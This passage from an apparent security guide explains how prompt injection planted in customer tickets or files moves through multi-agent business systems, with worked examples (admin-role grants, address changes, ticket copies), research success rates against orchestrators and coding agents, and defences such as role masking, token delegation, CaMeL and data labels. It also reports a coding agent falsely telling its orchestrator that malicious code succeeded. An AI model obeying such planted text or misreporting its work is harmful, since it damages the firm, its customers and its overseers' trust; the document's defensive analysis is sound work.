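The scores are only for sorting the routes. Multiplying ease by harm gives the same score to a route that gives an attacker an admin role and one that sets the wrong priority on a ticket. The first is clearly worse, so the table ranks tied routes by harm. Some firms would rank the admin role higher still. Estimates of harm are also steadier than estimates of ease, because an employee's stolen password can suddenly make a difficult route easy.

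A link shared by several routes can be a better place to start work than the highest-ranked route. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, suggests marking existing defences on the graph to see which links matter most. At the wholesale firm, routes 2 and 3 both end at the tool that changes addresses. Separating the two agents' teams would close only route 2, but having the tool check whose address a ticket may change would close both.

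## Deciding whose authority each agent uses

How much harm a route can do depends partly on the acting agent's run-as identity, the account whose permissions apply while it works. Business platforms offer up to three choices: the invoking user's permissions, a fixed account for the agent, or the credentials of whoever built it. For the accounts agent at the wholesale firm, these choices would have the following effects.

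| The accounts agent uses | Who can trigger the attack | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The invoking user's permissions | Only an employee who may edit accounts | What that employee may do |
| A fixed account | Anyone who may start the agents | What the account may do |
| Its builder's credentials | Anyone who may start the agents | What the builder may do, which can change with the builder's job |

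The agent's tools further limit the damage in each case. But none of the choices accounts for the customer who wrote the ticket, so none closes the injection route.

### The invoking user's permissions

Accounts on ServiceNow have roles that carry permissions. By default, an agent takes on the roles of whoever invokes it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* calls this the dynamic user. Copilot Studio has a similar option called end-user credentials. With this option, the agent asks the user to sign in to a connected service when a tool requires it, and Microsoft says the agent then can't do anything the user's own account doesn't allow.

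Workday, which makes personnel and payroll software, has a stricter version called delegate mode. According to Workday's *Setup Considerations*, an agent in this mode can do only what both the user's permissions and its own list of skills allow. An agent whose only skill is booking leave can't fetch a payslip, even for a user who is allowed to see it.

With any of these settings, when a junior employee triggers planted text, the agents can do only what that employee is allowed to do. The protection is weakest when senior people use agents to process text from strangers, as the administrator did in Costello's test. Companies can reduce this risk cheaply by giving administrators a second, ordinary account for routine work such as sorting tickets.

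The setting also needs a user, and there isn't one when a schedule or an incoming email starts the agent. Copilot Studio agents that rely on end-user credentials then fail. ServiceNow's agents run in a "system session", according to its *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. ServiceNow doesn't specify which roles that session has, so an administrator has to find out before letting an agent start automatically on strangers' tickets.

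### A fixed account for the agent

ServiceNow's alternative to the dynamic user is the AI user, an account with its own roles that stay the same no matter who invokes the agent. Workday's equivalent, ambient mode, is meant for background jobs. A Workday agent that works in both modes needs two accounts, and the audit log shows whether the agent acted alone or for a particular person.

An administrator can tell in advance what an agent with a fixed account can do. But companies often create such accounts to give agents more power than their users have, which can help attackers as well as users. ServiceNow's own example is an agent that needs elevated privileges and so succeeds "even when invoked by a user with lower privileges". If the acting agent in Costello's admin-role attack ran as an AI user allowed to grant that role, a request from the most junior person on the help desk would be enough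 for the attack to succeed.

A fixed account can also have fewer permissions than the people who use the agent, which is its main benefit against second-order injection. The wholesale firm could give its email-sorting agent an account that can only read incoming messages and set their category. The same limits would apply even when an administrator started the agent.

### The builder's credentials

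In Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent can connect its tools with their own login, which Microsoft calls maker-provided credentials. Colleagues can then use the agent without signing in to anything, and it can run in the background. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives the example of an agent that answers questions about Jira tickets on Slack. If the agent uses its builder's login, everyone on Slack, including subcontractors with guest accounts, can read what the builder can read in Jira.

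Running an agent on its builder's account is usually the worst of the three choices. The agent gets all of the builder's access, which nobody chose with the agent's job in mind and which may grow if the builder is promoted. Logs in the connected service may also record the agent's actions as the builder's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, warns that sharing credentials with agents leaves gaps in accountability.

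Builders may not choose this deliberately. BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, found that Copilot Studio often selects the maker's credentials. One of the company's researchers makes the stronger claim that they are the default in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*.

Administrators can now forbid them. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT firm itelio, the control was due for general release on 25 August 2026 and is off by default. Turning it on immediately affects every agent in the environment. Users have to sign in to each connected service, stored secrets such as API keys stop working, and any agent that starts on a schedule or in response to an event fails. A company that also runs background agents should therefore move them to a separate environment before turning the control on.

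For most agents that employees talk to, the invoking user's permissions are the best starting point, provided the company limits them to what the job needs. Background agents need fixed accounts with very few permissions. A builder's personal login is seldom a good choice for an agent that other people can invoke.

### How a token records who is acting for whom

When one agent passes work to another, the system at the end of the chain must identify whose authority the request carries. Many companies handle this with OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. An authorization server issues a token, a signed piece of data that contains the identity of its subject and the actions it permits. The system that holds the records checks the token, so the agent never needs the user's password.

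On-behalf-of authorization lets an agent act with permissions that a user has delegated to it. The main standard is RFC 8693, which Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describes as a way to trade one token for another. A request can include two tokens:

- the subject token identifies the party on whose behalf the agent will act;
- the actor token identifies the agent that will receive the delegated rights.

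If the request includes only a subject token, the agent gets a token that makes it indistinguishable from the user, which is called impersonation. If it includes both a subject token and an actor token, the server can issue a token that names the user as the subject and the agent in an "act" (actor) field. If that agent passes the work to another agent, the server can nest one "act" field inside another, with the current actor in the outermost field and the first actor in the innermost.

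If the wholesale firm's assistant, summarising agent and accounts agent all used this standard, the chain could look like this.

1. The support manager logs in and asks the assistant to summarise new tickets. The assistant sends the authorization server the manager's token as the subject and its own as the actor. It gets back a token that it can use to call the summarising agent.
2. The summarising agent reads the customer's ticket and follows the planted text. It trades the token it received for one that works with the accounts agent. The manager is still the subject. The summarising agent is now the current actor, with the assistant nested inside.
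3. The accounts agent makes another exchange, for a token that works with the customer database.
4. The database checks the signature and the expiry time. It confirms that the manager may change addresses and that the accounts agent may act for the manager. Then it changes the address.

The last token would look something like this, leaving out the signature and dates:

```
{
  "sub": "support-manager",
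  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "change-address",
  "act": {
    "sub": "accounts-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "summarising-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the subject, "aud" is the system that should accept the token, and "scope" lists what the token permits.

### Why a correct chain still permits the attack

Everything in that token is true. The manager started the work, and the three agents passed it along in the order shown. The customer doesn't appear because they never logged in or delegated anything. But the customer wrote the text that redirected the work in step 2, and the standard has no field to record that. Better signatures wouldn't help, since nobody forged or stole a token.

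The standard, published by the IETF, does not let the database use the chain to protect itself. It requires a system to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the database cannot refuse to change an address because the summarising agent, which reads strangers' tickets, appears among them. It must treat this request like any other from the accounts agent, although the list of earlier actors can help an investigator afterwards.

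The authorization server is in a better position to refuse. In step 2 the summarising agent is still making the request, so a local policy could deny it any token for changing accounts. RFC 8693 leaves such policies to each company but supplies some fields for them. One field, "may_act", names a party that is allowed to become the actor for a given subject. Another, the scope, limits what a token can be used for. If the assistant's first token allowed only reading tickets, and the server refused to add rights in later exchanges, the accounts agent could never get a token for changing an address. The standard allows a server to refuse added rights but doesn't require it.

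The standard also suggests short token lifetimes to limit the abuse of delegated rights. In one of its examples, a token lasts a minute. Workday's tokens last up to an hour for its own agents and up to four hours for other companies' agents. A short lifetime helps against someone who steals a token and tries it later, but it does little here because the agents can finish the whole attack while the manager waits for the summary.

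Passing the request through a shared record breaks the chain. Suppose the summarising agent writes the planted request into a customer's account notes. When an employee later asks the accounts agent to act on those notes, a new chain starts, with the accounts agent as its only actor. Even a system that ignored the standard and checked every earlier actor would not find the summarising agent in it.

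### Role masking as set intersection

ServiceNow's role masking limits how much of the invoking user's authority an agent can use. An administrator gives the agent a list of approved roles. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, the agent can use only the roles that are both on that list and assigned to the user.

Suppose an administrator has the roles admin, itil and hr_read, and the mask allows itil and task_editor. The itil role is standard for staff who work on tickets, and hr_read and task_editor are made up for this example.

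{admin, itil, hr_read} ∩ {itil, task_editor} = {itil}

The agent loses admin and hr_read because the mask doesn't include them. It doesn't gain task_editor, because a mask can only remove roles. Administrators can also put masks on the workflow above the agent and on the tools below it, and each mask can remove more roles.

The next table applies this to the three versions of Costello's attack. It is an illustration, not a test of the product. It assumes that granting the admin role requires the admin role and that the other two actions require only the itil role. The actual requirements depend on each company's ACLs and tools.

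| What the planted text asks for | Role needed | With the mask | With role masking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant someone the admin role | admin | Blocked | Allowed |
| Copy a restricted ticket | itil | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email a ticket's contents out of the company | itil | Allowed | Allowed |

So a mask can prevent the worst outcome, a lasting takeover of the platform, and still let information leak. The agent needs the itil role to sort tickets, and that role also gives it access to the restricted ticket. The mask would also have blocked the copy if only administrators could open the restricted ticket. Companies that keep sensitive tickets under a separate role therefore benefit more from masking than those that open every ticket to the whole help desk.

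ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* describes the system setting that turns on role masking. Unless this setting is true, agents inherit every role of the user who invokes them. Its default value is true but its fallback value is false, so masking is presumably off wherever the setting is missing, and ServiceNow advises administrators to make sure it exists. Someone also has to maintain the lists of roles, since the setting doesn't determine which roles an agent needs.

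The list of roles in a mask tends to grow. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, updated in November 2026, explains that several business units can share an agent and that each can add the roles it needs without affecting the other units' entries. If the personnel department added hr_read to the mask in the example, the agent would have {itil, hr_read} whenever this administrator used it, including for a ticket from a stranger. Each addition might look reasonable to the unit that made it, so somebody should review the combined list, or the units should use separate agents.

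### How an AI user's roles pass downstream

Role masks don't apply to a component that runs as an AI user, which keeps all of its assigned roles. ServiceNow says that tools always run as dynamic users. It uses "dynamic user" to mean whoever or whatever invoked the component, which may be a workflow or another agent, so a tool may not run with the permissions of the person who made the request.

Suppose a workflow runs as an AI user with the roles admin, itil and task_editor. It calls an agent that runs as a dynamic user and has the same mask as before.

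{admin, itil, task_editor} ∩ {itil, task_editor} = {itil, task_editor}

The agent's roles no longer depend on who started the workflow. The administrator in the earlier example didn't have task_editor, but the agent now does. It would have the same two roles if a trainee had started the workflow. Without a mask, the agent would inherit admin as well. An administrator who checks only the agent's own settings would see "dynamic user" and could easily miss this.

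The same inheritance can protect a company. If the workflow that reads strangers' tickets runs as an AI user with very few roles, every dynamic component below it gets at most those roles, even when an administrator starts the work. This is close to the rule David C passed on, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is reading.

This arrangement has two gaps. An acting agent with its own AI user would use that account's roles, even if the workflow had fewer. ServiceNow also describes the inheritance for a fixed sequence of workflow, agent and tool, but doesn't say whether the same identity reaches an agent that the Orchestrator finds through agent discovery, which was the connection Costello used. Companies should check this on their own systems before relying on the inheritance.

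Limited accounts can also make legitimate workflows fail. Before a workflow runs, its user must be allowed to invoke every assigned component that has its own ACL, even those the run won't use. If a workflow fails because of a component it doesn't need, removing that component is safer than adding roles to the AI user.

### Proposals for agent identity and narrower delegation

Much of the recent work on agent identity aims to show which agent did something. One example is Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, part of the system its customers use to manage accounts and logins. BeyondTrust's researchers found that a Copilot Studio agent registers there as an application and gets its own identity, which it can use to act for a user or independently. Administrators can see these agents on one page. This gives companies an alternative to builders' logins, but it wouldn't stop a second-order injection, because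 both agents would prove their identities correctly. The controls Kovacs described in October, which grant access for one task at a time, are more relevant.

Several groups have proposed extensions to OAuth as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless renewed. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, which has expired, would have identified the specific agent asking for a user's permission. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors in different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors. These proposals would make the wholesale firm's token easier to verify, but it would still be a genuine token for a harmful request.

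Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, come closer to a remedy. They point out that the "act" field shows who took part but not what limits applied at each handover. Their draft adds a signed record for every handover and requires each scope to be the same as the previous one or narrower. The record can also contain a detailed policy, such as one that lets an agent check inventory for item 123 and do nothing else.

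A policy like that could have stopped Costello's ticket copy. The categorising agent would have had permission to work only on INC0000002, and no agent it enlisted could have opened INC0000001. The narrowing rule would also protect the wholesale firm if the manager's request for a summary produced a token that allowed only reading tickets.

Those limits work only if they are set before an agent reads the ticket. In the draft, the agent that hands over the work proposes what the next one may do. If the summarising agent already had the right to change addresses, it could pass that right on after reading the planted text, and the chain would still satisfy the rule. An assistant that handles many kinds of request is likely to have a broad token from the moment the manager logs in. The company would have to work out what each request needs, which is hard when the request is as open as "deal with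 anything outstanding". The draft also lets the server ask the user before a risky handover. It covers only chains that run in a single line, not cases where several paths meet at one agent.

Other proposals also narrow what agents are authorized to do. NIST's August post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry the details of an authorization along a chain of services and help reduce the rights at each step. IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), another draft, would send the user's original intent along with the permitted actions. If that intent showed that the manager had asked only for a summary, a service would have grounds to refuse the new address, though some software would still have to check whether an action fits the intent. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine several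 of these extensions, including evidence of the user's consent.

NIST may eventually help systems trace who wrote a request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists areas that a NIST project might explore. One is tracking where prompts and input data came from, so that a system can consider their origin when it decides what an agent may do. With that information, a customer database could detect that the request for a new address began in another customer's ticket. The paper proposes no method, and the project would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

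*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of them, but the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as a potential one. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) In October, NIST followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). A separate set of guidelines, which NIST (2026) completed in September, is meant to keep tokens out of attackers' hands. That is worthwhile, but someone who plants an injected prompt never needs to obtain a token.

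| Proposal | State in early December 2026 | Would it stop the attack on the wholesale firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Available | No |
| Actor formats, from McGuinness | Draft, past its expiry date of 1 November | No |
| Verifiable actor chains, from Prasad and colleagues | Draft, expires 17 December | No |
| Delegation records, from Liu and colleagues | Draft, expires 8 December | Yes, if the first token allows only reading tickets |
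| Transaction Tokens | In development | Yes, on the same condition |
| The user's original intent, in *Agent Operation Authorization* | Draft, past its expiry date of 17 September | Possibly, if a service checks each action against the intent |
| Tracking where input came from, in the paper by Booth and colleagues | An area of interest, with no published design | Possibly, if a rule limits what a customer's text can cause |

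## Drawing the boundary between orchestrator and worker agents

A request in a stranger's ticket can come to look like an instruction from the company's own software. When an orchestrator manages the work, this happens in three steps.

1. A worker agent reads the ticket. Its model receives the text as the output of a tool, which developers train models to distrust.
2. The worker reports back. The orchestrator receives the stranger's request as part of its own worker's report.
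3. The orchestrator gives part of that report to a second worker as a task. The second worker receives it in the same form as a request from a user.

The request's wording may hardly change along the way, but the second worker can't tell that a customer wrote it, so it has little reason to refuse.

### How a worker's report redirects the orchestrator

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tests attacks on the orchestrator. It calls the method control-flow hijacking because the attack changes which agent acts next and what that agent does.

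In the simplest test, a user asks to see what a file contains. The agent that reads files opens it and finds a fake error report with an instruction for another agent to run the file as a program. The reading agent passes the report to the orchestrator. Because the orchestrator's job includes working around errors, it tells an agent that can run code to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

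The researchers tried this on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source multi-agent frameworks, with models from OpenAI and Google. They ran each variant ten times. A malicious web page got the systems to run the attacker's code between 45% and 64% of the time, depending on the orchestrator. Ordinary injection texts from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time.

The models date from 2024, so these percentages reveal little about current systems. Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, such as a file's contents, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. The weakness behind the percentages is hard to remove because an orchestrator needs the metadata to decide what to do next. If it ignored its workers' reports, it couldn't recover when a tool really failed.

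Caution by one worker agent didn't always help. In one run, a coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment warning against running it. A third agent then ran the code. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run it. A company that tests each worker separately could miss both failures.

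### How delegation turns a file's text into a user's request

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The system message has the most authority, followed by the user's messages and then the output of tools. The harness, which is the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools, labels each kind of text.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that harnesses can apply the wrong label when one agent delegates to another. The first agent reads something in a file and turns it into a task, which the harness then presents to the second agent as a user's message. The label is genuine because the harness adds it, whereas earlier attacks, such as those in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, forged the style or markings of a trusted message.

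The researchers tested six coding agents on a software project containing an attacker's files. They tried to achieve 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a service's secret key or deleting a database, with up to ten attempts at each. For comparison, they also tried three kinds of injection that didn't use delegation.

| Coding agent | Goals achieved without delegation | Goals achieved with delegation | Success per attempt with delegation |
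|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code can also have a second model review each action before it runs. Without delegation or a reviewer, only one attack had worked on these three, against Qwen Code, and the reviewer blocked it. With delegation, the attacker again achieved all 13 goals on all three. In one case the reviewer rated the action as high risk but still allowed it, on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had approved nothing, and the reviewer had read the delegated task with its misleading label.

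The label may not explain the whole difference. Without delegation, the first agent often inspected the attacker's script and rejected it, while the second agent often ran the script without inspecting it. A second agent that knows less about the job might run it uninspected under any label. The reviewer's stated reason is better evidence that the label matters.

Business platforms may label delegated tasks differently from coding agents, so a company should ask its vendor what the second agent's model receives. But the problem is widespread. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 12 harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, and got low-trust text into more trusted or longer-lasting parts of the model's input in all of them. Versions of Codex and Gemini CLI released since then are meant to reduce the risk.

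### Why private contexts help only in part

Many systems give each worker a private context that contains only its own task and the results of its own tools. This prevents an instruction planted in one worker's context from reaching the other workers directly. But workers still have to return their results, and in the attack on Gemini the calendar agent's output carried the planted text to the orchestrator.

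A private context can also hide evidence of an attack from the agent. If the wholesale firm's accounts agent receives only a request to change an address, it cannot check the request against the ticket. With the ticket, it might notice that one customer was asking to change another's account. But the ticket would also expose it to the planted text, so the company needs a way to tell the agent where a request came from without passing on the request's wording as an instruction.

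### Fixing the route before reading the ticket

One answer is to decide which agents and tools a job needs before any model reads outside text. CaMeL, a 2025 research design, does this for a single agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a privileged model, which writes a plan from the user's request alone;
- a quarantined model, which processes untrusted text but has no tools;
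- an interpreter, which runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before each tool call.

The privileged model never sees the ticket, so nothing in the ticket can add a step to the plan.

This protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside email address. The plans of the orchestrator and the database agent didn't change, but the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted text, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole message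 as a user's request and added a step to email the details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that in every system that meets three conditions, some user request will let untrusted data change an agent's plan. The conditions are that agents call other agents as tools, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and agents can use one tool's result in a call to another.

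The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message and variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instructions in the message but can't see the data in the variables, though its plan can use that data. In the Slack example, the message would tell the notification agent to send the attached text, and the summary would travel as a variable. The interpreter enforces the split by refusing any message that depends on a tool's output.

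The design was tested on an adapted version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email, payments and travel bookings. Some of the tasks include planted attacks. Five models were each tested on 949 attack cases.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
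| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. However, most of the improvement comes from two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help. The researchers point out that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 safe, because the benchmark may not include attacks strong enough to beat it. Multi-CaMeL's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

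On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the plan was made before the data was available. *Twin Agent* (2026) identifies the same limit in plan-first designs generally, which can't use information that appears only during the work unless they allow replanning or some restricted feedback. For example, a help-desk agent might discover halfway through a job that it needs a tool its plan left out.

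Several kinds of attack can still succeed against a fixed plan. For example, if the plan is to alert the duty manager about urgent tickets, an attacker can plant text that makes a ticket look urgent. This is called branch steering, because the attacker chooses among paths that the plan already contains.

An attacker can also supply false data to a step that the plan needs. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID in a recent message. Planted text in the message substituted a different ID. The agent followed its plan exactly and gave access to the wrong person. CaMeL can check data against security rules, but somebody has to write a rule for each case, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any rules.

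Multi-CaMeL also covers only systems in which each worker takes instructions from a single parent, which excludes agents that exchange work as equals or through shared records, such as the customer notes that reconnected the wholesale firm's separate teams. The current interpreter can miss some indirect ways untrusted data affects a value.

### Returning a menu choice instead of free text

The orchestrator sometimes needs to know what a ticket is about, for example to choose which team should handle it. A structured output can provide this without passing on the ticket's words. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the quarantined agent may return only restricted types of data, such as whole numbers and true-or-false answers, and not free text, which could contain an instruction.

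*L3M* (2026) applies the idea to sorting bug reports, which anyone can write. A reader with no access to the network or project files reads each report and returns one of three words to a separate agent, which acts on the report without reading it. Planted text can take over the reader, but it can change only which of the three words the reader returns.

The influence this gives an attacker has an upper limit. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among three carries at most about 1.58 bits. The limit holds only if the timing of the call and any errors carry no additional information.

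At the wholesale firm, the summarising agent could return a form with eight possible categories, four levels of urgency and a yes-or-no answer to whether the customer wants a reply. That allows 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 possible forms, or 6 bits of information. An attacker could get a ticket into the wrong queue, but couldn't use the form to name another customer's account.

This works only if the form tightly limits what each field accepts. A field that accepts any whole number couldn't contain a sentence, but it could still contain the wrong account number. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) requires a minimum and maximum for every number and a fixed list of options for every choice. The acting agent must also have no other way to read the ticket. As *L3M* points out, an agent that fetches the page itself will still read the planted text.

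A form can't express everything a job may need, such as a customer's new address. In the content-masking design, the user has to approve each free-text answer. They see the agent's question, the untrusted text and the proposed answer, and can accept, reject or edit the answer. This works for an occasional name or address, but a help desk whose tickets all need free text would need someone to check every one.

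### Attaching labels that show where data came from

Information-flow control uses labels to let text move more freely while keeping a record of its origin. Software outside the model labels each piece of data, works out labels for anything derived from it, and checks the labels before a tool runs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, describes two kinds of label.

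An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both is untrusted, so a summary of a stranger's ticket is untrusted even if the company's own agent wrote it. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If a text draws on two sources, *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read the result, *z*:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Two rules use these labels. Under the first, a tool with serious effects may run only if the decision to call it came from trusted information. Under the second, a tool may send data to a group of people only if everyone in the group is already allowed to read it. A tool that sends data has to satisfy at least one of the two rules.

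Costello's ticket copy would have broken both rules. It would have broken the first because the planted ticket, which was untrusted, prompted the copy. For the second, suppose that only the administrator could read INC0000001, but the planter could also read INC0000002. The software would have refused to copy text from the first ticket into the second because the planter could read the second but not the first. ServiceNow's ACLs didn't compare who could read each ticket.

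Labels are less rigid than a fixed plan. FIDES, an earlier design that Kolluri and colleagues built on, lets an agent continue working after it reads untrusted text but restricts what it may do. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) similarly lets a worker keep some of its tools after reading untrusted data.

In earlier tests, defences such as CaMeL and FIDES cut the completion rate on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, because in practice an agent without labels has to ask a person before every serious action. They measured the share of tasks that agents could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, the share was 24.3% for an ordinary agent, 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for their own design, Prudentia. Prudentia gives the planning model the rules so that it can look for a plan that satisfies them.

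The drawbacks depend on the task. On a second benchmark, agents only had to post a comment or vote for a post, so they never needed to act on what strangers had written. Prudentia blocked every attack, asked for no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But when a user wants an agent to do what an email asks, the agent has to act on untrusted text, and a person usually has to approve either the email or each action. If someone marks a whole email as trusted, any text an attacker planted in it becomes trusted too. The researchers optimistically assumed that people would reject every harmful action they were asked to approve.

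These tests used one agent at a time. In a team of agents, the labels have to stay attached to the data at every handover. *SafeFlow* (2026) carries them through messages, delegated tasks and tool calls, so it can find a dangerous path that could not be detected by looking at any one agent. Shared records, such as the wholesale firm's customer notes, have to keep the labels too.

The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* notes that existing methods slow agents down considerably and that the field still needs good rules for relaxing labels safely. Without such rules, an agent that has read one untrusted email may have to treat everything it writes afterwards as untrusted.

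### Enforcing rules on calls between agents

A company can also leave the agents' plans and messages alone and control what they may lead to. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that the agents can't change. SEAgent, the software by Ji and colleagues that draws a graph of agents' activity as they work, is an example. Each rule has three parts:

- a path, such as one from any unverified agent to any tool;
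- a condition, such as the tool being able to do serious harm;
- a response, which is to block the action, allow it or ask the user.

A path can include any number of intermediate agents, so an attacker can't evade the rule by sending a request through a harmless agent. In the SEAgent paper's multi-agent example, a web-browsing agent from an outside developer secretly sends a smart-lock agent a request to open the front door. The lock agent is trustworthy and is allowed to use the lock, but SEAgent blocks the action because the path began with an unverified agent.

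In the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. In single-agent tests, SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and about 5% of those that needed three or more.

However, the researchers used different sets of tasks to measure how well the rules stop attacks and how much they hinder legitimate work. The tests of legitimate work may have included few jobs that start with an email or a ticket, which such rules can also block. The evidence for teams of agents is weaker still, because the front-door attack was a single case study and the researchers didn't apply any rules when they measured how many tasks teams could complete.

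SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, so an attacker can use any route the administrator didn't think of. When it prompts a user about an action, the user can also allow that pattern permanently. A company that has already listed its agents' routes could instead permit only the few calls its work requires. The accounts agent might then accept work only in jobs that began with an employee's request to edit an account.

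### Applying a fixed route to the ticket summary

The wholesale firm's support manager wants a summary of new tickets, one of which contains a request to change another customer's address. The table compares what happens with and without multi-CaMeL.

| Step | Without multi-CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for a summary | The orchestrator starts work and chooses each step as results arrive | A privileged model writes the plan: have the summarising agent summarise the tickets, then show the result |
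| The summarising agent reads the planted text | The text reaches the model that chooses the agent's next step | The text reaches only a quarantined model with no tools |
| The planted text calls for another agent | The summarising agent asks the accounts agent to change the address | **Blocked.** The plan has no call to the accounts agent, and the quarantined model can't make one |
| The summary comes back | The orchestrator's model reads it and may act on it | The plan passes it to the manager's screen without the privileged model reading it |
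| The manager reads the summary | The address has already changed | The summary may be false or misleading, but the address is the same |

The other designs would stop the attack at different points. If the summarising agent had to report back in a structured form, the form would have no room for the request. Labels would mark the request as coming from untrusted text, which would stop the accounts agent's tool from running. An access rule could block either the call to the accounts agent or the tool call that followed.

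A fixed route suits summaries because the manager's request determines in advance which agents and tools are needed. Suppose the manager instead asks the assistant to summarise the tickets and make any address changes that customers have requested. The plan now needs a call to the accounts agent, with the account number and new address taken from each ticket. Planted text can supply another customer's account number. The fixed route wouldn't block this, because the message to the accounts agent would contain only the plan's instructions, and the false number would be passed as a variable, as designed.

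Stopping this version of the attack requires a rule on the tool itself that a customer's ticket may change only that customer's address. Multi-CaMeL can help enforce the rule because it tracks where each value came from as the value passes between agents, but the firm still has to write the rule.

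## Changing the settings and placing human approval

A rule on the tool that changes addresses would protect the wholesale firm, but someone has to write it. Changing the platforms' own settings is the quickest way to start because it requires no new code. For agents already in use, this order works best.

| Step | What it prevents | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove tools an agent doesn't need | Any attack that needs that agent to use that tool | Rare jobs that nobody remembered |
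| 2. Put agents that read outsiders' text and agents with powerful tools in different teams | Direct calls between them | Jobs that run from message to action without a person |
| 3. Turn off discovery and connections that nobody uses | Calls that nobody planned | Reaching an agent by describing a task in chat |
| 4. Require approval for tools that can do serious harm | Harmful actions that a person recognises | Speed, and jobs that run unattended |
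| 5. Tighten who may invoke each agent | Use by people with no need for the agent | Workflows whose users lack one of the required roles |

The first three steps close routes without relying on anyone's attention afterwards. Approval works only if a person notices something wrong, so it is best kept for the actions that remain. The one exception to this order is when a company finds a route from a web form to an administrator role. It should then put the tool that grants roles under approval the same day, before starting on the first step.

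### Removing tools, and the salary test

Pat Casey, ServiceNow's technology chief, told Analytics India Magazine that in an internal security test in 2025, staff persuaded an agent built for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries (retold in Cross, 2026, *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*). The agent had a function that could write to the pay database, and nothing stopped it from using that function, although nobody had intended it to.

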